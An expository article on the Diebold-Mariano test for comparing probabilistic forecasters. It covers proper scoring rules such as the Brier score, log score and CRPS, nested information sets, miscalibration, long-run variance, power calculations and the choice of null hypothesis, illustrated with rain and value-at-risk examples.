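# Testing whether one probabilistic forecaster has information another lacks: score differences and the central limit theorem for dependent data

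## What is compared when two probabilistic forecasters are scored?

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two series of forecasts of the same events. Its user scores each forecast against what happened, takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each occasion, and checks whether the average difference is too large to attribute to chance. The economists Francis X. Diebold and Roberto S. Mariano proposed it in 1991 for forecasts of single numbers, such as next year's inflation rate. Meteorologists and economists now also apply it to probability forecasts, where a better average score can be a sign that one forecaster had information the other lacked.

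Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, scored competing day-ahead rain probabilities for Niamey, the capital of Niger, on the same 86 days between July and September 2016. The penalty scale ran from 0 (best) to 1. A climatology, which is a forecast from past rain frequencies, averaged .234, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, averaged .206. The ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, 52 parallel runs of a physical weather model, averaged .266. Someone who knew the season's overall rain frequency and forecast it every day would have done better, averaging .244. A statistically corrected version of the ensemble averaged .232.

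The regression beat the climatology by .028. There is some reason to believe in that lead, because the regression had more information. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation*, describe the original model of this type as using rainfall from one and two days earlier at correlated locations. But the 86 days cover only a single rainy season. The corrected ensemble also beat the climatology, by .002, and few people would expect that lead to last. As Diebold (2012) put it in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, one has to ask whether the winner is "truly superior or merely lucky", because one forecaster nearly always comes first in a sample, even when the forecasters are equally good.

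### Forecasts and scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a yes/no event such as rain tomorrow, the distribution is given by one number, the probability p that the event happens. For a quantity such as millimetres of rain, it can be written as a function F(x), the probability that the outcome will be x or less.

A scoring rule S assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a forecast P and an outcome y. Lower scores are better here, though in part of the literature higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) remark in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such penalties should be called loss functions, but that it is too late to change the convention.

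Some penalties are unsuitable for comparing forecasters because a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. One example is the absolute error |p − y|, where p is the reported probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 when reporting 1. A ranking by average absolute error would therefore put a forecaster who exaggerates ahead of an honest one with the same beliefs.

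Propriety rules this out. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of forecast P when the outcome really follows the distribution Q. The rule is *proper* if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when P = Q.

The oldest example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 and which lies behind the Niamey figures. For a yes/no event it is (p − y)². The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines. If the event has true probability q, the expected score of a forecast p is

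q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), does not contain p, and the square is zero only at p = q. The forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent now expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 from reporting 100 per cent. Even a forecaster who knows q exactly expects a penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest when q = 1/2.

Some scoring rules are proper but not strictly proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the example of misclassification error, which counts how often the forecast was on the wrong side of one half. It treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, so a forecaster with much better probabilities may score no better under it.

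The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or the density for continuous quantities, that the forecast gave to the outcome y. For a yes/no event, the score is −log p if the event occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not. The score is strictly proper and has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and their average score stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

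The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to whole distributions. Pick a threshold, say 10 mm of rain. The forecast implies a probability that the day's rain will not exceed it, and one can give that probability a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on no rain and half on exactly 10 mm, and 4 mm falls. Between 0 and 10 mm the gap is one half at every threshold, its square is 0.25, and the score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 mm. For a forecaster who names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is just the distance between that value and the outcome. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

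### The score difference

Call the baseline forecaster A and the challenger B. Let A_t and B_t be their forecasts for the outcome Y_t, both of which they issue h periods beforehand; h is the *forecast horizon*, and equals 1 for tomorrow's rain in a daily series. The score difference is

d_t = S(A_t, Y_t) − S(B_t, Y_t).

Scores are penalties, so a positive d_t favours B. At Niamey, with the climatology as A and the regression as B, d_t averaged .234 − .206 = .028. Five invented days show how such an average is calculated under the Brier score.

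| Day | Rain | A_t | B_t | Score of A | Score of B | d_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | no | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3 | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | −0.17 |
| 4 | no | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | no | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Mean | | | | 0.326 | 0.278 | 0.048 |

Most of the movement in the two score columns is common to both. Day 3 was a nasty surprise for A and B alike, and day 4 was easy for both. None of that bears on which forecaster is better, and subtraction removes much of it. For the Brier score the algebra makes this plain:

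d_t = (A_t − B_t)(A_t + B_t − 2Y_t).

The second bracket always lies between −2 and 2, so the magnitude of d_t is at most twice the gap between the two forecasters' probabilities. On days when they give the same probability, d_t is zero, however poor their forecasts were.

The gain shows up in the variance, which obeys

Var(d_t) = Var(score of A) + Var(score of B) − 2 Cov(score of A, score of B).

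In the table, the sample variances of the two score columns are about 0.054 and 0.104. A test for two independent samples would add them to get 0.158, but the variance of d_t is 0.017, roughly a ninth of that. The test would therefore overstate the noise and could miss a real difference. *Testing the tests* (2018), a simulation study of procedures for comparing weather and climate models, starts from the same problem, that rival models may well be correlated because they predict the same state of the atmosphere.

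Pairing does not always lower the variance. If A says 0.9 every day and B says 0.1 every day, a wet day gives A a good score and B a very bad one, and a dry day does the reverse. The covariance between their scores is therefore negative, and d_t swings between −0.8 and 0.8. The paired calculation is still correct, whereas the independent-samples formula would ignore the covariance and understate the variance of the difference.

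### The hypothesis, and two ways to be wrong

The average of d_t estimates the expected score difference, μ = E(d_t). The null hypothesis is that the two forecasters have equal expected scores, so μ = 0. The alternative is μ ≠ 0, or μ > 0 if the analyst is interested only in an advantage for B. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the average of d_t is large compared with its estimated standard error, and otherwise keeps it.

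*Size* is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true. The analyst chooses a nominal value, usually 5 per cent, but the actual size may differ because the standard error is only an estimate. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. It depends on how large μ is, how noisy the differences are and how many there are.

A test on one season of data can have quite low power. Suppose the regression's true advantage at Niamey is the observed .028, d_t has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the days are independent. The standard error over 86 days is then about .027, and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect the advantage about 18 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 625 days, or more than seven such seasons. Failing to reject after one season would therefore be very weak evidence that the regression is no better.

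High power is also of little use if the size is wrong. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a comparison between a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed Student t distribution, and calculated the greatest power that any test with a true 5 per cent size could have. Some versions of the Diebold-Mariano test exceeded this maximum, but only because they rejected a true null more than 5 per cent of the time.

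### Stability and memory over time

The differences have a single mean μ only if they come from a stable source. A series is *stationary* if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The wait for a bus at eight each morning is roughly stationary as long as the timetable and the traffic stay the same. It may be two minutes one day and nine another, but the spread in October looks like the spread in March. Diebold's test requires a weaker version, covariance stationarity, under which d_t always has the same mean and the same finite, non-zero variance, and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Diebold concedes that no economic series meets this condition exactly, but defends it as a useful approximation, which the analyst can check by plotting d_t and looking for trends or breaks.

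Subtracting the scores also removes any drift they share. If the weather becomes harder to predict over the years, for example, and this adds the same drift to both forecasters' scores, each series is non-stationary, but their difference d_t may be stationary. A drift that affects A more than B does not cancel completely.

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Rain is autocorrelated in many climates, where it is more likely after a wet day than after a dry one. The test is concerned with autocorrelation in d_t, which need not follow from autocorrelation in the rain, but there are good reasons to expect it. Jarman and Smith, in *Quantifying the Predictability of a Predictand*, point out that predictability varies, so that skill on one occasion is related to skill on the next. If B's advantage shows mainly in unsettled weather, that advantage will come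 in spells.

A longer horizon has a similar effect. Forecasters who look three days ahead issue Thursday's forecast on Monday and Friday's on Tuesday. An unexpected storm system that forms on Wednesday can make both forecasts inaccurate. Lerch and colleagues note that even when forecasts make the best possible use of their information, errors at horizon h can be related up to h − 1 periods apart. This source of dependence disappears at horizon 1.

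With positive autocorrelation, 86 days provide less evidence than 86 independent days would, and a standard error that ignores the autocorrelation will be too small. Stationarity alone does not guarantee that the average of d_t converges to μ. That guarantee also requires ergodicity.

### Where the test came from

Diebold and Mariano (1991) wrote *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* that summer, while Diebold was visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and the bank published it in September as a discussion paper. Their test worked for many measures of accuracy besides squared error, and it allowed forecast errors to be non-normal, biased, autocorrelated and correlated between the two forecasters. *Econometrica* rejected the paper. By Diebold's account, the journal took a long time to do so and sent a quarter-page report whose writer was bewildered that anyone would care about the subject.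 The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* accepted the paper and published it as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). A year later *Econometrica* published an extension of it. By June 2026 the economics index EconPapers listed 5,455 citations of the 1995 article.

The original test compared point forecasts, and its d_t was the difference between two losses, each a function of a forecast error. In Diebold's example, a survey of professional forecasters predicted US inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, compared with 1.92 for forecasts from the bond market. The analyst doesn't need to know how either forecast was made. It may come from a panel of experts or a market price instead of a model.

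Because the test does not depend on where the forecasts come from, it extends easily to whole distributions, with a scoring rule replacing the loss function. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, used the logarithmic score and let the user attach weights to the outcomes of most interest, such as very high inflation. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, objected that such weights allow hedging, in which a forecaster lowers the expected penalty by reporting something other than an honest belief. They based their test on weighted versions of the CRPS, which remain proper.

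## Does better information mean a better expected score?

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Forecaster A knows only this and says 0.5 every day. Forecaster B also sees a signal each morning, which is high or low equally often. After a high signal the chance of rain is 0.7, and after a low one it is 0.3. If B reports these probabilities, B's expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 after either signal, while A's is 0.25, so the signal improves the expected score by 0.04.

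B will still score worse than A on many days. Three in ten days with a high signal stay dry, and on those B scores 0.49 to A's 0.25. But B scores better on average, and this is not particular to these numbers. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who knows everything another knows never has the worse expected score, provided both make the best possible use of what they know.

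### Nested information sets

An *information set* is everything a forecaster can condition on when issuing a forecast. Formally, it is a sigma-algebra, the collection of all events that the forecaster can tell have happened or not. Two information sets are *nested* if one contains the other. The *ideal forecast* for an information set is the conditional distribution of the outcome given that set. In the example, the ideal forecast is 0.5 for A and either 0.7 or 0.3 for B, depending on the signal.

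Write I_A and I_B for the two information sets, with I_A inside I_B, and A* and B* for the ideal forecasts. Then

E S(B*, Y) ≤ E S(A*, Y),

with equality only if A* and B* are the same distribution with probability one.

The proof conditions on what B knows. Fix everything in I_B on some occasion, for instance that the signal was high this morning. The outcome then follows the distribution B*. A's forecast is fixed too, because A has no information that B lacks. Under a proper rule no fixed forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, so

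E[S(B*, Y) | I_B] ≤ E[S(A*, Y) | I_B].

Averaging both sides over B's possible states of information gives the result. The gap between the two sides is never negative, so its average is zero only if the gap is zero with probability one. Under a strictly proper rule, that means A* = B*.

This argument requires B's forecast to be ideal, because the inequality holds only for the true conditional distribution. A's forecast need not be ideal, since an ideal B has an expected score at least as good as that of any forecaster whose information B also has, however well that forecaster uses it.

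Suppose B has A's information plus some extra information H. Holzmann and Eulert also show that the expected scores are equal if and only if the outcome and H are conditionally independent given I_A, meaning that H adds nothing about the outcome to what A already knows. H can meet this condition and still be correlated with the outcome. For example, if tomorrow's value of a series depends on the past only through today's value, last week's values may be strongly correlated with tomorrow's, but they don't help a forecaster who knows today's. H can also be independent of the outcome and still be useful to B. Suppose the outcome is whether two fair coins match. The second coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but it determines the outcome for a forecaster who has already seen the first.

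When forecasters each report a single number, they can have equal expected scores even if one has more information. Holzmann and Eulert give an example in which a coin toss decides whether the outcome comes from a standard normal distribution or from a wider one, shifted so that both have the same quantile at a chosen level. Knowing the toss always changes the forecast distribution but never that quantile. Comparing quantile forecasts at that level would therefore show no difference, whereas comparing the full distributions with a strictly proper score would.

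### Imitating a forecaster

For events with finitely many outcomes, the result is older and was first stated in terms of forecasts rather than information sets. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) considered two well-calibrated forecasters, meaning that when either gives a probability of x, it rains on a fraction x of those days. B is *at least as refined* as A if someone who saw only B's forecasts could imitate A's by randomising. Suppose B says 0.7 and 0.3 equally often, and A says 0.6 or 0.4. On hearing 0.7, the imitator says 0.6 with probability 3/4 and 0.4 with probability 1/4, and does the opposite on hearing 0.3. When the imitator says 0.6, the chance of rain is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the imitator is also well calibrated, but has an expected Brier score of 0.24 to B's 0.21. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that the more refined of two well-calibrated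 forecasters has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule.

Refinement covers more cases than nesting because it depends only on how each forecaster's own forecasts relate to the outcome. Suppose A is a real forecaster who says 0.6 or 0.4 based on a private signal, and that A's and B's signals are independent given whether it rained. B is still more refined than A, and the scores are still 0.24 and 0.21, but A now has information that B lacks. When B says 0.7 and A says 0.6, the chance of rain is about 0.78, which neither of them reported.

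DeGroot and Fienberg have a separate condition for A having nothing to add to B, which is that the probability of rain given both forecasts depends only on B's. This is the discrete form of the conditional-independence requirement. If it holds, one can imitate A from B's forecasts, but the private-signal example shows that one can sometimes imitate A even when it doesn't hold. A's forecasts can therefore be useful alongside B's even when B scores better, and encompassing tests examine whether they are.

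*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the theory to any finite list of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) used the same inequality as a lemma in designing payments for crowd workers. Holzmann and Eulert extended the tie condition to real-valued outcomes, such as rainfall in millimetres or the return on a share.

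### How much is the extra information worth?

The size of the gain depends on how far the extra information moves the ideal forecast. To measure this, define the *divergence* of a forecast P from a true distribution Q as

d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q),

the expected penalty for reporting P beyond what even a forecaster who knew Q would pay. Under a proper rule it is never negative. For nested information sets and ideal forecasts,

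μ = E d(A*, B*).

With the Brier score for a yes/no event, the divergence is (A* − B*)², so the gain is the average squared distance between the two ideal probabilities. In the rain example that distance is always 0.2, so the gain is 0.2² = 0.04.

The logarithmic score connects the gain to information theory. The expected log score of an ideal forecast is the *conditional entropy* of the outcome, written H(Y | I), a standard measure of the uncertainty that remains once one has the information I. Subtracting the two expected scores gives

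μ = H(Y | I_A) − H(Y | I_B) = I(Y; I_B | I_A).

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between the outcome and B's information, given A's. It is by definition the amount by which B's extra information reduces the remaining uncertainty. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the identity for finitely many outcomes as a special case of a result for all proper rules. In the rain example, A's expected log score is log 2 = 0.693 and B's is 0.611, so the signal carries 0.082 nats of information about the rain. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

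Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, used the identity to work out how the value of information changes with the forecast horizon. Let each value of a series be φ times the previous one plus independent normal noise. A knows only the long-run distribution, and B also knows the latest value. At horizon h, B's expected lead in log score is

−½ log(1 − φ^(2h)).

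With φ = 0.95, the formula gives an advantage of 1.16 nats one step ahead, 0.22 at ten steps and 0.02 at thirty. With φ = 0.3, the advantage is only 0.047 nats at one step and 0.004 at two, so a test would need a very long record to detect it. The advantage does not always decline steadily as the horizon grows. In Catt's example of a series with a twelve-period season, knowing the latest value adds almost nothing to the expected score six periods ahead, but about half a nat at twelve.

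### A simulation with value-at-risk forecasts

Holzmann and Eulert measured the gain for a forecast that banks use in setting aside capital. *Value at risk* at the 1 per cent level is the return that a portfolio will fall short of on only 1 per cent of occasions. They simulated daily returns from a GARCH model, in which volatility comes in spells:

R_t = σ_t ε_t, with σ_t² = 0.01 + 0.088 R_{t−1}² + 0.902 σ_{t−1}²,

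where ε_t is standard normal noise. A large move in either direction raises the variance for the days that follow. Forecaster A ignores the past and gives the same long-run quantile every day. B knows the whole history of returns and the true parameters, and so knows how volatile the market currently is.

The forecasts are single numbers, so Holzmann and Eulert scored them with a rule for quantiles, which a version of their theorem covers. They scaled the rule so that the expected score of an ideal forecast equals the *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 1, 5 or 20 per cent of cases, depending on the level. They give the sample size as 300,000 for forecasts one day ahead and 100,000 for longer horizons, but their printed test statistics for the longer horizons correspond to about 25,000. The table shows how much lower B's average score was than A's.

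| Horizon | 1% level | 5% level | 20% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31% | 15% | 4% |
| 2 days | 21% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 days | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| 66 days | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The average score for one-day-ahead forecasts at the 1 per cent level fell from 3.627 to 2.511. Knowing the current volatility matters most for forecasting extreme losses, which happen mainly when volatility is high.

At 66 days, about a quarter of a year of trading, the gain was about 2 per cent or less at every level, and none of the differences was statistically significant. By the theorem, an ideal B still has an expected score no worse than A's, so these results concern only the size of the gain and how hard it is to detect. The estimate at the 1 per cent level is very imprecise. Its test statistic is only 0.3, which implies a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with a true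 gain of 10 per cent. At the 20 per cent level, the standard error is roughly 1.5 points. B was also not perfectly ideal beyond one day, because Holzmann and Eulert approximated each of its quantiles from 1,000 simulated returns. The approximation error should make the gain look slightly smaller than it is.

### Forecasts that are not ideal

Real forecasters are not ideal, and then the one with more information can lose. Let A and B now stand for the forecasts they actually issue. Given A's information the outcome follows A*, so the expected penalty for reporting A is that of A* plus the divergence of A from A*. The same holds for B. Subtracting one from the other gives

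μ = [E S(A*, Y) − E S(B*, Y)] + [E d(A, A*) − E d(B, B*)].

The first bracket is the difference in information, which cannot be negative if B knows everything A knows. The second is the difference in *miscalibration*, which can have either sign. A forecaster's miscalibration is the average divergence of their forecasts from their own ideal forecasts.

In a variant of the rain example, B still sees the signal but overstates what it implies, while A still forecasts 0.5, the ideal forecast given A's information. The scores are expected Brier scores.

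| B's forecasts | B's score | Information | B's miscalibration | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.2725 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | −0.0225 |

Mild exaggeration worsens B's expected score only slightly, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. If B forecasts 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty cancels the benefit of the signal. The null hypothesis of equal expected scores is then true, even though B has information that A lacks. If B forecasts 0.95 and 0.05, its expected score is worse than that of a forecaster who gives the same probability every day.

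B's forecasts still contain the information. Someone who knows that it rains on only 70 per cent of the days when B says 0.95 could replace 0.95 with 0.7 and 0.05 with 0.3, and score 0.21. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that such recalibration always improves a miscalibrated forecaster's expected score if the true frequencies are known. Something similar may have happened at Niamey, where the European ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast before statistical correction and better after it.

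The split also means that a positive μ need not reflect better information. If the exaggerating forecaster is the baseline and the one who says 0.5 is the challenger, the challenger wins by 0.0225 despite having strictly less information. A significant lead is therefore evidence of better information only to the extent that one can rule out a difference in miscalibration. Bröcker concluded more generally that we can't know in advance how a score will rank two unreliable forecasters, even if one of them could imitate the other.

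In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated both effects together. They generated failure times for 10,000 products, each the sum of three independent parts with means of 3, 2 and 1 months. Three of their forecasters made ideal use of increasing amounts of information.

| Forecaster | Mean CRPS | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
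| Ideal, knows none of the parts | 1.374 | 2.275 |
| Ideal, knows the first part | 0.949 | 1.858 |
| Ideal, knows the first two parts | 0.495 | 0.992 |
| Knows the first two parts, overestimates the third | 1.001 | 1.429 |

Under both scores, the ideal forecasters rank in order of how much information they have. Knowing the first part lowers the mean log score by 0.417, close to the exact mutual information of 0.409 nats calculated from the entropies of the distributions. The last forecaster took the mean of the third part to be 3 months instead of 1. This mistake raised the mean CRPS by 0.506, more than the 0.454 by which knowing the second part lowered it, so the forecaster did worse than a less well-informed one. Under the log score, the mistake raised the mean by 0.437 and the knowledge lowered it by 0.866, so the same forecaster did better than the less well-informed one. Even the best-informed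 ideal forecaster can lose under an improper score. When Taggart and colleagues also scored the forecasts by the density they gave to the outcome, a forecaster who had the same information as the best-informed ideal forecaster but underestimated the third part came first.

Whether forecasts are miscalibrated depends on the information they are judged against. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a forecaster who can see whether the chance of an event is 0.9 or 0.1, each equally often, but says 0.5 every time. The event happens half the time, so the forecasts pass a calibration check that uses no other information. Given what the forecaster can see, however, they are miscalibrated, and their expected Brier score is 0.16 higher than if the forecaster reported the 0.9 or 0.1. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls this *grouping loss*, the gap between the information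 available and the information used. Recalibration cannot remove the loss, because the forecasts do not contain the missing information. A comparison of scores can therefore detect better information only if the forecasts use it.

Many pairs of forecasters do not have nested information sets. One analyst may follow the oil market and another the labour market. According to *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018), such diversity is common in applications, and organisers of forecast surveys and contests often encourage it. Without nesting, the first bracket may be positive under one proper scoring rule and negative under another, even if both forecasters are ideal.

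Models usually fall short of the ideal because someone has to choose and estimate them. Holzmann and Eulert repeated their value-at-risk comparison on the German DAX share index from 2001 to 2013, re-estimating the model from the latest 500 days. For one-day-ahead forecasts at the 1 per cent level, B's average score was 28 per cent lower than A's, nearly as large a gain as in the simulation. They then compared forecasts for portfolios of two German shares, where A used only the portfolio's past returns and B used those of each share, which is strictly more information. In simulations with known parameters, the extra information had lowered the score by at most 6 per cent. On the real returns, B needed a more complicated model and did worse than A in 5 of 12 portfolios. None of the 12 differences was statistically significant.

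## How does the test turn score differences into a verdict?

The Diebold-Mariano test, or DM test for short, has five steps.

1. On each of n occasions, subtract B's score from A's to get d_t.
2. Average the n differences. Call the average d̄.
3. Estimate the *long-run variance* of d_t, which is its variance plus twice the sum of its autocovariances (its covariances with its own earlier values). Call the estimate σ̂².
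4. Divide d̄ by its standard error, σ̂/√n. The result is the DM statistic, z = √n d̄ / σ̂.
5. Use the standard normal distribution to find the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this extreme if the two expected scores were equal.

Diebold calls the procedure almost embarrassingly simple, since it only tests whether the mean of a series is zero. The one complication is the dependence over time in step 3. For forecasts h periods ahead, Lerch and colleagues describe one estimate that includes only the first h − 1 autocovariances and another that gives less weight to those at longer lags.

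In the rain example, A always says 0.5 and B says 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the signal. B's forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 on 70 per cent of days. On those days B scores 0.09 and A scores 0.25, so d_t is 0.16. On the other days B scores 0.49 and A still scores 0.25, so d_t is −0.24. The mean of d_t is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.16² + 0.3 × 0.24² − 0.04² = 0.0336, which gives a standard deviation of 0.183.

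Suppose B is on the right side on 70 of 100 independent days. Then d̄ is 0.04, its standard error is 0.183/10 = 0.0183, and z is about 2.18. The two-sided p-value is 0.029, and the one-sided p-value, which counts only results in B's favour, is 0.015.

Dependence between days can change the verdict. If each day's difference had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and none with earlier days', the long-run variance would be 0.0336 × (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.0538. The same average lead would then give a z of 1.72. The one-sided p-value would rise to 0.042 and the two-sided p-value to 0.085, so the two-sided test would no longer reject at the 5 per cent level.

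A p-value of 0.029 is calculated on the assumption that the forecasters are equally good, so it does not mean that there is a 2.9 per cent chance that they are.

### The same test as a regression

One can also run the test as a regression of d_t on a constant:

d_t = μ + e_t.

Least squares chooses the number m that minimises the sum of (d_t − m)². Setting the derivative to zero gives m = d̄, so the estimated constant is the average score difference. The default standard error in regression software assumes that the errors e_t are uncorrelated. Replacing it with a heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) standard error, σ̂/√n, makes the t-statistic on the constant equal to the DM statistic, apart from small-sample adjustments that some packages make.

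The regression form makes it easy to examine when one forecaster does better. For example, Diebold suggests adding a business-cycle variable if relative accuracy may differ between recessions and expansions.

### How long a record does the test need?

For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level to have 80 per cent power, the number of occasions must be roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² σ²/μ²,

where σ² is the long-run variance. The first number is the critical value that z must exceed, and the second is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80 per cent of the time. In the rain example σ²/μ² is 0.0336/0.0016 = 21, so the test needs about 130 days. A two-sided test replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and needs about 165. With the day-to-day correlation of 0.3, the one-sided test would need about 208.

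Weak signals take far longer to detect. If the signal only moved the chance of rain to 0.55 or 0.45, an ideal B would have an expected lead of 0.05² = 0.0025. The standard deviation of the differences would also fall, to about 0.05, but the test would still need about 2,450 days, or nearly seven years.

### Which null hypothesis?

The analyst has to choose a null hypothesis before looking at the scores. The three common choices are shown here with their rejection rules for a 5 per cent test.

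| Question | Null | Alternative | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the expected scores differ? | μ = 0 | μ ≠ 0 | z < −1.96 or z > 1.96 |
| Is B better? | μ ≤ 0 | μ > 0 | z > 1.645 |
| Is A better? | μ ≥ 0 | μ < 0 | z < −1.645 |

In *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, Brehmer (2017) describes the second null as the hypothesis that A's forecasts are at least as good as B's. This is the natural null for someone who suspects that B has extra information, because useful information should improve B's expected score.

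The null μ ≤ 0 covers many possible values of μ, but a critical value chosen for μ = 0 works for all of them. To see why, split the statistic in two:

z = √n (d̄ − μ)/σ̂ + √n μ/σ̂.

The first term is approximately standard normal whatever the value of μ. The second term is zero when μ = 0. When μ < 0, it is negative, which makes a large positive z less likely. For a given variance, false rejections are therefore most common at μ = 0.

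The exaggerating versions of B illustrate this. Each sees the same signal and is on the right side of one half with probability 0.7, but more extreme forecasts incur a larger penalty when they are wrong, so B must be right more often to match A's score. The table gives exact probabilities for a one-sided test over 100 independent days.

| B's forecasts | μ | Right days to break even | Right days to reject | Probability of rejecting |
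|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 60 | 68 | 71% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.03 | 65 | 73 | 30% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 70 | 77 | 8% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | −0.0225 | 72.5 | 80 | 2% |

The null is true in the last two rows, and the test rejects it more often when μ is exactly zero. The rejection rate there is 8 per cent instead of the nominal 5 because the normal distribution is only an approximation at 100 days. Requiring 78 right days instead of 77 would lower the rate to about 5 per cent.

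Some researchers report both one-sided tests, as *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (the 2026 electricity study) does for every pair of models in every price area. If μ = 0 for a pair, each test has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting, so the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is 10 per cent. The chance is also 10 per cent if an analyst looks at which forecaster is ahead and then tests only in that direction. Electricity forecasters can also test each of the day's 24 hours separately, but if all 24 nulls are true, they should expect 1.2 false rejections at the 5 per cent level. The study instead used a test that combines the errors for all 24 hours into one daily difference.

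### Who has to prove what?

The choice between the one-sided nulls can decide the verdict when the evidence is weak. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) discusses a bank that wants to use its own risk model (B) in place of a regulator's standard method (A). If the null is that the bank's model is at least as good, the bank passes unless the data show otherwise. If the null is that its model is at most as good, the bank has to show that its model is better. The paper compares the second rule to drug approval, where a company has to show in clinical trials that its product works.

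One proposal is to use both tests and sort the results into three zones. At the 5 per cent level, the bank's model is in the green zone if z is above 1.645, in the red zone if z is below −1.645 and in the yellow zone otherwise. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) notes that the two tests cannot both reject. In the yellow zone neither test rejects, so whether the bank passes depends entirely on which null the regulator adopted.

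Fissler and colleagues also simulated the test with a better-informed forecaster. Each day's return was normally distributed around a mean that changed from day to day. The bank knew the day's mean, while the standard method used only the long-run distribution of returns. Both forecasts were ideal given the information used. The test compared their 1 per cent value-at-risk forecasts in 10,000 simulated records of 250 days. It put the bank in the green zone in 88 per cent of the records, in the yellow zone in 12 per cent and in the red zone in none.

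They then swapped the roles, giving the bank less information than the regulator. Traditional checks, which test only whether the bank's forecasts are correct given the information behind them, tended to accept its cruder model. A comparative test avoids this problem because swapping the forecasters only reverses the sign of z, so about 88 per cent of records should now fall in the red zone.

### What if the test does not reject?

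In 12 per cent of those simulated records, the test failed to show that the bank's forecasts were better, even though they were. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is evidence of equality only if the test would probably have detected a difference that mattered. Fissler and colleagues quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that a null hypothesis is "never proved or established".

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two groups of neural networks with a naive forecast that tomorrow's value of the S&P 500 share index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the naive forecast had the smaller average error. The DM statistics were 1.35 and 1.15 in its favour (two-sided p-values of about 0.18 and 0.25). The paper concludes that the test lacked the power to show a meaningful difference, and does not claim that the networks matched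 the naive forecast.

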